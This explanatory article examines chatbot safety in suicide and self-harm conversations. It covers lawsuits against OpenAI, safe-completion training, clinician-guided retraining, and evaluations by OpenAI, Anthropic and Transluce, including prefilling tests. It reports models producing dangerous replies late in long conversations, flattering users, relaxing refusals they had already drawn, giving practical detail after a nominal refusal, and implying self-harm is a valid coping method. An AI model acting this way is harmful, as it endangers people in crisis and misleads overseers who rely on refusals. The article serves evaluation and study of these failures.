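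Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still write something dangerous in another reply, so the number of referrals is weak evidence that the other replies were safe. Selected excerpts can't show how often dangerous replies occurred. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what caused his death, but they are also the kind of risk the safeguards are supposed to handle. Outsiders can't resolve much of this dispute while the transcripts remain sealed.

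The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, placed the Raine case in a single coordinated proceeding with eleven other suits. OpenAI supported the coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until a trial judge was appointed. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that by July, plaintiffs' lawyers were telling the court that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more. Swift expected the litigation to last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). KQED's courtroom report of 1 December 2026, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility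 as an open question.

Eight US state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

### Why safeguards might weaken in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued, describes several safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to acknowledge a person's feelings and refer them to a crisis line. Classifiers block replies that go against this training, and their settings are stricter for minors. The app also suggests a break during very long sessions.

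OpenAI then acknowledges in the statement that these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly gives a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but much later in the exchange writes something its safeguards should have prevented. The company also found that its classifiers sometimes failed to block a reply, usually because they underestimated how serious it was.

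OpenAI doesn't explain why the training degrades. Part of the problem is that a long conversation gives a model more chances to fail. If each reply independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is about 1% over ten replies and about 63% over a thousand. OpenAI's example fits this constant failure rate as well as it fits a real decline. To tell them apart, a tester would have to send the same message early and late in many conversations and compare the failure rates. OpenAI later reported that its October 2025 model's safety "holds up better" over long conversations than its predecessor's, which suggests a real decline as well.

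The conversation itself could cause such a decline, because each reply depends on everything before it. Experiments have shown that a few examples can change the character of a base model's answers, and that tuned models often continue a harmful reply once it has begun. Fifty gloomy, intimate exchanges would plausibly make another more likely, but those experiments used short texts and didn't test ChatGPT.

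Emotional conversations can also move a model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with its role as an assistant. Researchers have measured this in several models, though nobody has shown that it happened in the conversations behind the lawsuits.

Preference training can make a model favor agreeable replies, which might add to the effect. If a model agrees slightly too readily in one reply, that reply becomes part of the context that shapes the next one. The plaintiffs who asked the San Francisco Superior Court to coordinate the cases allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT with heightened flattery, human-like mannerisms and a persistent memory of personal details, and that these features made users dependent on it. OpenAI writes that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention", whereas Chai had trained its reward model for that purpose. But a model can become too agreeable even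 if nobody intends to keep users talking, because raters also like agreement.

Another possible cause is that the training conversations were mostly short. A model that has learned to respond to a disclosure in the first message might respond less well to one in the two-hundredth. This is still a guess, but OpenAI could easily check it.

The cause is clearer when the conversations are separate. A new chat may not include the text of the old one, and a model can't take account of a disclosure that isn't in the text it receives. OpenAI said it was working on this problem, and returned to it in 2026.

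### Safe completion

Earlier the same month, OpenAI had released GPT-5 with a new kind of safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the problem with the older kind. The model learned to either answer a request fully or refuse it, so its response depended on how the request sounded. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3 model received two questions about setting off fireworks from a distance, both asking for the same technical details. It fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

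Safe completion is instead based on whether the reply is safe. In the first stage, a model receives a request and OpenAI's written policy for that subject, reasons about the policy and drafts an answer. A second model discards unsafe drafts. OpenAI then trains the final model on the remaining reasoning and answers without showing it the policy, so it learns to apply the policy from memory. The final model can answer directly, give general guidance that leaves out dangerous detail, or decline and suggest an alternative.

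Reinforcement learning comes next. Two reward models score each reply from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and training uses the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's well-being and underlying goals in another way, such as by explaining a refusal and offering something useful. The safety score is 1 for a reply that fully follows the policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for a borderline reply.

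Here is how the scores might look for replies to the page from the suicide-pact story, sent without any instruction (the numbers are invented):

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continues the scene and encourages the pact | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Crisis response | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Writing advice, with a direct question about the sender's safety | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
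| Writing advice that makes the deaths seem peaceful | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The harmful continuation gets no reward, however well written it is. The bare refusal gets little, which is an improvement on training that gives full marks for any correct refusal. But the last row scores higher than the crisis response. Because the scores are multiplied, a severe violation gets no reward, but a mild one only reduces it, and extra helpfulness can make up for the reduction. The outcome depends on whether the safety model classifies a gentle, romantic account of suicide as dangerous.

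To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained one model to refuse and another to give safe completions, using similar architectures, pretraining data and amounts of safety training. Both models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, four times each, and a reasoning model graded the replies. The safe-completion model was safer on "dual-use" prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored, on average, more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Its unsafe replies tended to be less harmful than those of the refusal-trained model.

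Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, then compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illegal or otherwise illicit behaviour:

| | Refusal training | Safe completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of replies rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons in which reviewers found the reply more helpful | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The safety difference is small, and Yuan and colleagues describe the two models as matched on safety. The evidence is clearer that the second model was more useful without being less safe. Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5's reasoning version and found larger safety gains, of 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so safe completion may account for only part of the gains.

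The comparison reports results for illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, but not for suicide or self-harm, and its findings may not extend to them. Under OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour, the model should disengage politely when a user states a clear intent to cause harm. When a user intends to harm themselves, disengaging is close to the opposite of what clinicians recommend, so the self-harm policy has to differ. A reply that offers general guidance on well-being without helping with the stated task also gets only 2 points out of 4 on the test's helpfulness scale, so a good crisis response would often rank just above a bare refusal.

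Safe completion still suits texts about suicide and self-harm better than refusal training. It rewards a model for giving the most useful safe reply, even when the model can't tell for certain whether a novelist or a person in danger sent the text. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, though safe completion was only one of the differences between the two models.

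### Retraining with clinicians

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again, this time for conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the process.

OpenAI first mapped out the kinds of harm it wanted to prevent and wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and distinguish desirable from undesirable replies. It also changed its public Model Spec to call for closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk, such as a user saying that their family would manage better without them.

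OpenAI then began to measure how often the problems occurred and consulted outside experts on its definitions. It has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them contributed. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages. Others rated or analysed replies from different models, or advised on the approach. OpenAI doesn't say how much of their work was used for training and how much for testing.

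OpenAI says little about the training itself. It says that it "post-trained" the model, meaning that it continued training after pretraining, and changed the product at the same time. ChatGPT began moving some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, gave more people access to crisis hotlines and reminded users to take breaks. Some of the improvement that OpenAI reports in replies during live use may come from these product changes and not from the new training.

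Finally, it measured the results. For suicide and self-harm, it reported these figures:

| Measurement | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | Previous GPT-5 | Replies with the desired behaviour rose from 77% to 91% |
| Clinicians' ratings of replies in difficult conversations (n = 630) | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired replies |
| Estimate from live use | Model before the update | 65% fewer replies that fell short of the desired behaviour |

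The first two results have different starting points, so they can't be combined. In the automated test, undesired replies fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61% in less than two months. The clinicians' comparison starts from GPT-4o, the model named in the Raine complaint. OpenAI gives no rates for this comparison, so the 52% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 19% or from 4% to 2%.

Clinicians also disagreed about which replies were undesired, reaching the same conclusion in 71% to 77% of cases across the mental health subjects. If half the replies were desirable, two clinicians judging at random would agree half the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a score of about 0.42 to 0.54, compared with 0.77 for the specially trained clinicians who tested VERA-MH. A model that follows OpenAI's guides 91% of the time therefore won't necessarily satisfy a given clinician 91% of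 the time.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a second set of scores. For these scores, another language model checks only whether a reply contains something that OpenAI's policies forbid.

| Category | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Self-harm, with an image in the message | 0.994 | 0.994 |

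The scores are shares of acceptable replies. In the first two categories, the share of forbidden replies fell by a little under half, from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11.0%. This test sets a lower standard than the automated test above. A cold refusal that asks no question and gives no helpline would presumably pass because it contains nothing forbidden, but a clinician might well mark it as a failure. The system card also reports how well the models resist deliberate attempts to get around their safeguards, but that part has no self-harm category.

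OpenAI carried out or organised all of these measurements. The clinicians who rated the replies came from a network that also helped shape the model, so ratings of ChatGPT by clinicians outside the company are a useful check.

### What difficult test sets do to the percentages

The 11% rate of forbidden replies to requests about self-harm instructions comes from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to go wrong. It doesn't mean that one in nine such requests to ChatGPT got a forbidden reply. Difficult conversations are useful for comparing models, because a test on which every model scores 99.9% can't show which one is better.

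The share of difficult conversations in ordinary use therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that 1% of conversations about suicide are as difficult as those in the test, and that a model fails in 9% of them and in 0.1% of the others:

overall failure rate = 0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0019

That is about 0.19%, or roughly one-fiftieth of the rate in the test. If 20% of the conversations were that difficult, the overall rate would be about 1.9%. OpenAI doesn't publish the share of difficult conversations, so nobody outside the company can convert its test scores into a failure rate for ChatGPT users. The difficult conversations may also matter most, since a long, ambiguous exchange with someone who hides their intentions is hard for the model and dangerous for the person.

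Choosing difficult cases can also exaggerate a new model's improvement over older ones. OpenAI built the system-card tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. Suppose an old and a new model each fail in 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, with 20 failures in common. A test made up of the old model's 100 failures would give the old model 0% and the new one 80%, although the two are equally safe overall.

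OpenAI's tests are less lopsided than this, since the August model already passed most of the self-harm cases. The effect may be larger in the two categories OpenAI introduced with the update. The share of acceptable replies rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and from 0.273 to 0.926 for signs of psychosis, mania or isolated delusions. But these were also new targets for training, while OpenAI had been working on self-harm for years, so one would expect larger gains anyway.

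The October model was very probably better than its predecessor, because the tests, the fall measured in live use and the clinicians' ratings all suggest so and are unlikely to all be wrong. How often it still failed is much less certain.

OpenAI tested long conversations separately, using realistic cases that were likely to produce failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. It doesn't say whether this refers to single replies or whole conversations. If each reply had an independent 95% chance of being safe, only about 8% of fifty-reply conversations would be safe throughout, compared with 95% if the figure refers to whole conversations. OpenAI's chart of the improvement covers conversations in which someone asks for instructions for suicide or self-harm, so it doesn't measure how the models handle a companion-like conversation that slowly becomes hopeless without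 such a request.

### How many people this affects

In the same statement, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure of 1.2 million people a week comes from this percentage, assuming about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This percentage is lower, even though it covers a wider range of signs, because someone who writes one such message in a week may write dozens of unrelated ones.

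Estimates of something this rare depend heavily on the tool that detects it. Suppose that 0.10% of users really do show these signs, and that the tool finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.10% of everyone else:

share flagged = 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0018

The tool would report 0.18%, nearly double the true rate, and it would be wrong about more than half of the people it flagged. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for rare diseases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The estimates could also be too low, because people who only hint at suicide don't count as showing explicit signs.

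Even if the true figure were a third of OpenAI's estimate, it would still be 400,000 people a week. If each of them received one important reply and 0.19% of those were bad, as in the invented example above, there would be about 760 bad replies a week. Most would probably be unhelpful rather than dangerous, but a chatbot with this many users needs a failure rate far below what a test with 1,000 conversations can measure.

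### Carrying warning signs between conversations

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry signs of serious risk from earlier chats into new ones. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, not to personalise ordinary chats. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long it should influence replies.

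Suppose that someone tells ChatGPT on Monday that they are a burden to everyone and can't go on. On Thursday, in a new chat, they paste in the suicide-pact story and ask for the next scene. Without Monday's conversation, this looks like a request from a novelist. Say that the chance of danger is then 1 in 1,000, and that Monday's message is 100 times as likely from someone in danger as from someone who isn't:

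odds of danger = (1 / 999) × 100 ≈ 0.10

That is a probability of about 9%. The note therefore moves the request from well below to well above about 1%, one of the thresholds worked out earlier for sending a crisis response. (These numbers are also invented.) Thursday's message is the same in both cases, so no amount of training on that message alone could teach the model to distinguish them.

The notes can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Factual errors matter because they could carry over from one conversation to the next. If a note recorded a character's despair as the author's own, ChatGPT might treat the novelist's every later request for help with the book as a warning sign. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without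 the notes, which is reassuring but doesn't cover this case.

Privacy is a harder problem because some people keep quiet about suicidal thoughts for fear of what others will do with the information. A stored note, even a temporary one, could make them more guarded. OpenAI has not reported testing whether the notes affect what people disclose.

The same update included new training to recognise danger that builds up within a single conversation. OpenAI reports that "safe-response performance improved by 50%" in difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Across separate conversations, it reports a 39% improvement with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. For harm to other people, it reports gains of 16% within a single conversation and 52% across separate ones.

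OpenAI gives no absolute rates for these tests, but its percentages limit what the earlier rates could have been. If a 50% improvement means that the share of safe replies grew by half, the earlier share was at most two thirds, because the new one can't exceed 100%. By the same reasoning, the earlier share across separate conversations was at most about 72%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier shares were at most 50% and 61%. The only reassuring reading is that unsafe replies fell by half, which is possible from any earlier share, but the phrase doesn't naturally mean that.

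So before this update, ChatGPT probably gave an unsafe or inadequate reply in at least a third of these difficult long conversations, seven months after OpenAI had reported reliability of over 95% in an earlier test. The two results are compatible because the tests were different. The newer one measured whether the model recognised that something said much earlier had changed the meaning of a later, ordinary-looking request. That is harder than refusing an open request for instructions, and such conversations are probably closer to how a person in danger would talk over several weeks.

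## Anthropic's tests of Claude in conversations already under way

In December 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether Claude models can recover after a conversation has gone wrong, which matters if safeguards can weaken during long conversations. The models took over real conversations that earlier Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately in 91% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, and the older Claude Opus 4.1 in 36%.

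### Taking over an older model's conversation

Users had shared the conversations anonymously through the feedback button in Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app. In these conversations, they had written about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, and an older Claude model had replied. Anthropic asked a newer model to continue each conversation, presenting the older model's replies as the newer model's own. This technique is called prefilling. Models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, so prefilling makes it harder for the newer model to change direction.

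This is the closest published test to giving a tuned assistant the suicide-pact story, because the text is already heading somewhere dangerous and the model either takes it further or turns away. The test is harder than the story in that the bad lines are in the assistant's own turns rather than a character's dialogue. It is also easier in that Claude presumably starts a new reply, whereas Qi and colleagues made models continue from the middle of a harmful one. Safety tuning has most effect on the opening words, so a score of 91% doesn't show how often Opus 4.5 would stop halfway through a harmful paragraph.

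As Anthropic points out, the test also doesn't estimate how often Claude gives a first bad reply. The chance of two bad replies in a row is the chance that the first is bad multiplied by the chance that a second one follows it, and the test estimates only the second factor. If the chance of a first bad reply were 1% for both models (an invented figure), Opus 4.5 would give two in a row in about 0.09% of conversations and Opus 4.1 in about 0.64%.

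Even the second factor is uncertain, because the earlier replies came from a different model. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that tuned models were more certain when processing their own answers than other models' answers, so they evidently distinguish between the two to some extent. Opus 4.5 might abandon an older model's approach more readily than its own, in which case 91% is too high.

The choice of conversations may also have widened the gap between the models. Anthropic says it did not specifically filter for inappropriate replies in a similar test on another subject, which implies that it did so here. If Opus 4.1 shares weaknesses with the models that wrote those replies, the filter selected conversations in which Opus 4.1 was likely to fail. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 91% to 36%. Anthropic gives no margins of error for the three percentages.

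The other test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It used the same method on a broad set of older conversations, and the scores were much lower. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushing back, which its testers sometimes found excessive. It had reduced the pushback in Opus 4.5 and thinks there is a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

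These percentages are hard to interpret because some of the unfiltered conversations may have needed little correction. But they contrast sharply with the results of another Anthropic test, in which a second model played out worrying scenarios with Claude over dozens of exchanges. In that test, the three newer models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy. Evidently, a model that avoids flattery in conversations it has conducted itself can still go along with it when taking over a conversation that already contains it.

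Sycophancy could matter in a conversation about suicide. Someone who has been told all evening that their family would be better off without them needs the model to question that belief as well as provide a helpline. Opus 4.5 recovered well in conversations about suicide or self-harm, but its sycophancy score leaves some doubt about whether it would challenge a hopeless belief after appearing to accept it for fifty messages.

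### Single messages and whole conversations

Anthropic published results from two conventional tests alongside the prefilling test. The single-turn test uses isolated messages, and the multi-turn test uses whole conversations. Anthropic ran all three tests without the system prompt that Claude normally receives in the app, so that the results would reflect the model's own tendencies.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Whole conversations | Prefilled conversations |
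| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The three models score almost the same on single messages, so a company that ran only that test could have released any of them with similar confidence. Sonnet 4.5 scores 0.1 points higher than Opus 4.5 on single messages but 18 points lower on prefilled conversations. Opus 4.1 fails twice as often as Opus 4.5 on single messages, about three times as often in whole conversations and seven times as often after prefilling.

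The messages were synthetic. Some were harmless, such as questions about research into suicide prevention. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.075% of these, and Opus 4.1 refused none. Others were ambiguous, including fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress. The suicide-pact story belongs in this group, but Anthropic published percentages only for clearly risky and clearly harmless messages.

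The multi-turn test checks whether Claude avoids harm and also, for example, whether it asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. It penalises both refusing too much and revealing too much. Anthropic thinks the newer models improved partly because they are better at acknowledging what users believe without reinforcing it.

The three columns therefore use different standards, so their scores should not be subtracted from one another. Opus 4.5 scored higher on prefilled conversations than on whole ones, although prefilling is supposed to be the harder test. A prefilled conversation may give the model fewer chances to make a mistake, or the graders may have judged it more leniently.

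Scores could drop in longer conversations because each reply is another chance to fail. If every reply by Opus 4.5 had an independent 1.4% chance of failing, as in the single-turn test, about 86% of conversations would be faultless after 11 replies. For Opus 4.1, with its 2.8% failure rate, it would take about 20 replies to reach 56%. If the conversations were equally long for both models, the added chances to fail can't explain both scores. Opus 4.1's performance probably declined more as conversations developed, although the stricter standard could also have affected it more.

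### The effect of the system prompt

In tests of newer models, the results depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads first. On 1 September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and safety of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two are the same model with different safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic ran the tests below without those and other production safeguards. It ran each test twice, once through the developer interface with no system prompt and once with a nearly final version of the app's system prompt.

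For the test conversations, experts at Anthropic describe a simulated user's personality, aims and tactics, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes that user's messages. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

| Model | Single messages, no prompt | Single messages, app's prompt | Conversations, no prompt | Conversations, app's prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
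| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 100% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 100% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 99.82% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 99.91% | 58% (±14) | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.67% | not available | 54% (±14) | not available |

Without a prompt, Fable 5.1 passes almost all single-message tests but fails two conversations in five. If each reply had an independent 0.7% chance of failing, a conversation would need about 73 replies to reach that failure rate. Much of the gap must therefore come from the stricter standard, the way conversations develop, or both. A curt refusal would presumably pass the single-message test, which only requires a harmless reply, but could fail a conversation test that also requires support.

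The app's prompt raises the conversation score by 34 points for Fable 5.1 and by 21 to 42 points for the other models tested with and without it. Without a prompt, the best and worst models are only 15 points apart. In this test of conversations about suicide and self-harm, the system prompt makes more difference than the choice among these models.

The margins of error are too wide to compare scores that are close together. If ±14 is an ordinary 95% margin, the test used roughly 50 conversations, and Fable 5.1 failed about 20 of them without the prompt and three with it. That improvement is too large to be chance. But the difference between Fable 5.1's 94% and Fable 5's 100% is only about three conversations, and a model that passes all 50 could still have a true failure rate of around 6%.

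A system prompt can have this effect without changing the model's weights, because every later prediction depends on it. Instructions about handling distress make a careful reply more likely, just as a charity's name and opening hours made the base model likely to continue with helpline advice. Tuning has also taught the assistant to follow such instructions. The prompt stays in the text as the conversation grows, so it can counteract some of the influence of earlier replies.

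The score of 94% may slightly overstate how well the prompt works with real users. Shortly before launch, Anthropic revised the prompt to address weaknesses that its reviewers had found in Fable 5.1. If they found these in the test conversations, the prompt was partly tailored to the test. Simulated users may also be easier to help than real ones. A model playing someone in despair may express feelings more clearly than a tired person would, and a Claude model writing the user's messages might miss the same kinds of hint as the Claude model answering them.

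The prompt increases refusals of harmless messages only slightly. Fable 5.1 refused 0.45% of harmless messages about suicide and self-harm (about one in 220) with the prompt and none without it. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 also refused 0.45%.

### Developers who write their own prompt

Companies that build products on Claude don't automatically get the app's prompt. Most write their own, so neither set of results describes their products exactly. If a homework tutor's prompt says nothing about distress, the model would probably score closer to 60% than to 94%. The Chai conversations suggest that a prompt asking for a devoted companion who never breaks character could make the model do worse than it does with no prompt.

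Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress. Developers can start from the Claude app's system prompts, which Anthropic publishes. Copying the relevant passages would be easy, but they might work less well alongside instructions to stay cheerful or discuss only algebra. Developers would have to test the combination in whole conversations, since the model without a system prompt already passes over 99% of single-message tests and those would therefore reveal almost nothing.

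The people using such products may also be more vulnerable. Claude.ai is for adults only, but Anthropic allows business customers to serve minors if they apply additional safeguards. So a teenager could use the model through a tutoring app whose developer never considered that users might bring up suicide.

Anthropic had already relied on its prompt in this way in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It reported that the models had become worse in some respects at responding to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that changing the app's prompt had largely fixed the problem. A prompt is much quicker to change than a model's training, so this is a sensible fix just before a launch, but it protects only people who use the model with that prompt. Three months later, Fable 5.1 scored 60% without the prompt and Mythos 5 scored 54%, a difference well within the margins of error.

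### Comparing scores across releases

In conversations without a system prompt, Opus 4.5 scored 86% in the December results and Opus 5 scored 69%. Anthropic changed its tests between the two, so the lower score may not reflect a real decline. Such changes can affect scores considerably. Claude Opus 4.6 originally scored 82% in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos Preview, the same model scored 64% under updated grading.

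If the new grading had lowered Opus 4.5's score by the same 18 points, the model would have scored 68%, almost identical to Opus 5. A change in grading could therefore account for the whole decline, though there is no reason to expect exactly the same loss. The content of the tests also changed, because Anthropic had separated suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, which now has its own evaluation (*Section 8*). In the September report, Anthropic warns that older models' scores differ from those it published before because of "routine evaluation updates".

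Scores can therefore be compared only within one version of a test, such as the September table, and even there small differences mean little. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, like their successors, are two forms of one model, yet they scored 58% and 54% without a prompt. This four-point gap gives a rough idea of how much scores can vary without any relevant difference in the model.

Newer releases add little to the September table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. Anthropic released upgrades to Fable and Mythos on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the figures for Fable 5.1 now describe the previous version. Anthropic did not report a prefilling test on suicide and self-harm for Fable 5.1, so it is unclear whether that model recovers from a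 bad conversation as well as Opus 4.5 did.

### What reviewers found in the conversations

Experts at Anthropic also read the test conversations. They found that, across harmful subjects in general, Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before the user's purpose was clear and "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn". It was also somewhat more likely than Mythos 5 to comply with a harmful request when the user gave a respectable reason, such as an academic exercise. Anthropic had seen similar weaknesses in Opus 5 with fiction and role-play. The reviewers did not find these problems everywhere, and the app's prompt reduced them.

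These remarks aren't specifically about suicide, but they complicate the idea that a model continues as it began. An earlier refusal is also part of the conversation, and consistency should make the next refusal more likely. If the model complies anyway, the user's messages must sometimes influence it more than its own do. By the tenth request, the user has written a good deal about why an exception would be reasonable, and training on people's preferences has already made the model inclined to agree.

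In single-turn tests, mostly on illegal drugs, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 tended to decline the explicit request and then give closely related practical detail in the same reply, often while trying to make the activity safer. Qi and colleagues had found that base models rarely gave a harmful answer after an opening apology. Fable 5.1's failures are subtler because the reply never openly reverses its refusal, and a test that looks only for phrases such as "I cannot" would count them as refusals.

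On suicide and self-harm, the reviewers mainly criticized Mythos 5.1 for tending to imply that self-harm was a valid way of coping, by acknowledging that it can relieve or regulate difficult emotions. The model also sometimes endorsed users' fears about seeking help and slightly amplified their accounts of bad experiences with crisis services. Anthropic considers these statements undesirable even though they always came in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the person to human support.

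This is hard to judge because a clinician might also acknowledge that self-harm brings someone relief, to understand why they do it. The clinician can then watch how the patient reacts and return to the remark the following week. A chatbot's sentence stays on the screen, where a person looking for permission can reread it without the rest of the reply. It also stays in the text the model uses to predict its next reply, so one concession can make another more likely.

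Anthropic added language to the app's prompt that steers Claude away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user describes it that way. This only partly solved the problem. A model that has learned to be warm and agreeable will probably tend to agree with a person's own account of what helps them rather than question it.

The reviewers also found improvements. Mythos 5.1 was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts, as clinical guidance recommends, and to distinguish those thoughts from urges to self-harm without wanting to die. It was less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm that cause physical discomfort. Clinicians dispute the use of these substitutes, and research has not shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm. Mythos 5.1 also did not promise that a call to a crisis line would never involve the emergency services.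 Such a promise could be false, and someone who relied on it might never trust a helpline again.

### The classifier and the crisis banner

Anthropic also runs a classifier on Claude.ai that scans active conversations for moments when someone might need further support. It flags fiction about suicide and self-harm too, so the pact story should trigger it no matter who sent the page.

The app then displays a banner that lets the user chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or find services in their country. The listings come from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of verified crisis services in more than 170 countries. They include the 988 Lifeline in the United States and Canada, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and Life Link in Japan. Anthropic has also begun working with IASP, which is gathering advice from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal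 thoughts. Anthropic plans to use this advice in training Claude, designing the app and evaluating both.

Unlike Claude, the classifier only reads the conversation, so it has no tendency to stay consistent with what Claude has already written. It can show a helpline banner even while Claude is agreeing sympathetically with a user that nothing will improve. The banner doesn't correct Claude's reply, however, so the user may read that agreement directly above an invitation to call someone.

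The two safeguards give less protection together if they tend to fail in the same conversations. Suppose Claude replies inappropriately in 6% of conversations about suicide, as in the September test with the app's prompt, and the classifier misses 10% of risky conversations (an invented figure). If the failures are unrelated, both safeguards fail in 0.6% of conversations. But both are more likely to miss the risk when a person only hints at suicide. If the classifier misses half of the conversations that Claude handles badly, both fail in 3%.

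Anthropic has published no figures on how often the classifier misses someone or raises a false alarm, or on how many people use the banner to contact a service. Counting clicks would not show how many more people get help because of the banner, since some of those who clicked would have found a helpline anyway. The company could learn more by showing everyone a banner, varying its wording or position between groups, and measuring how many people in each group reach a service.

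## Transluce's test of suicide fiction and farewell notes

OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models in different ways, so we can't tell from their scores whose models respond better. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published results for 77 model variants from eight developers. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they still wrote fiction about it when details in the conversation suggested the story might be about the user. This case resembles the suicide-pact story, except that the conversation contains some evidence about who is asking.

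### Simulated users and automated judges

Transluce created 157 simulated users experiencing suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, many of them designed as difficult cases. The simulated users had more than 50,000 conversations with models released between May 2024 and July 2026. These conversations contained over a million messages, or about 20 each, half of them from the model. If the conversations were spread evenly, each model variant had about 650, or four with each simulated user.

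Using the same profiles for every model makes the comparison fairer, since no two real users have the same conversation. It also avoids exposing anyone in crisis to a bad reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats from a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the chats themselves, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. It has also released a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

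Automated judges graded each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts from organisations such as Crisis Text Line and the American Psychological Association. Half of these behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis, while the rest are more exploratory and were identified by Transluce during the study. Writing fiction about what may be the user's own suicide is one of the exploratory behaviours, so its effect on the user is much less certain than the effect of openly encouraging suicide.

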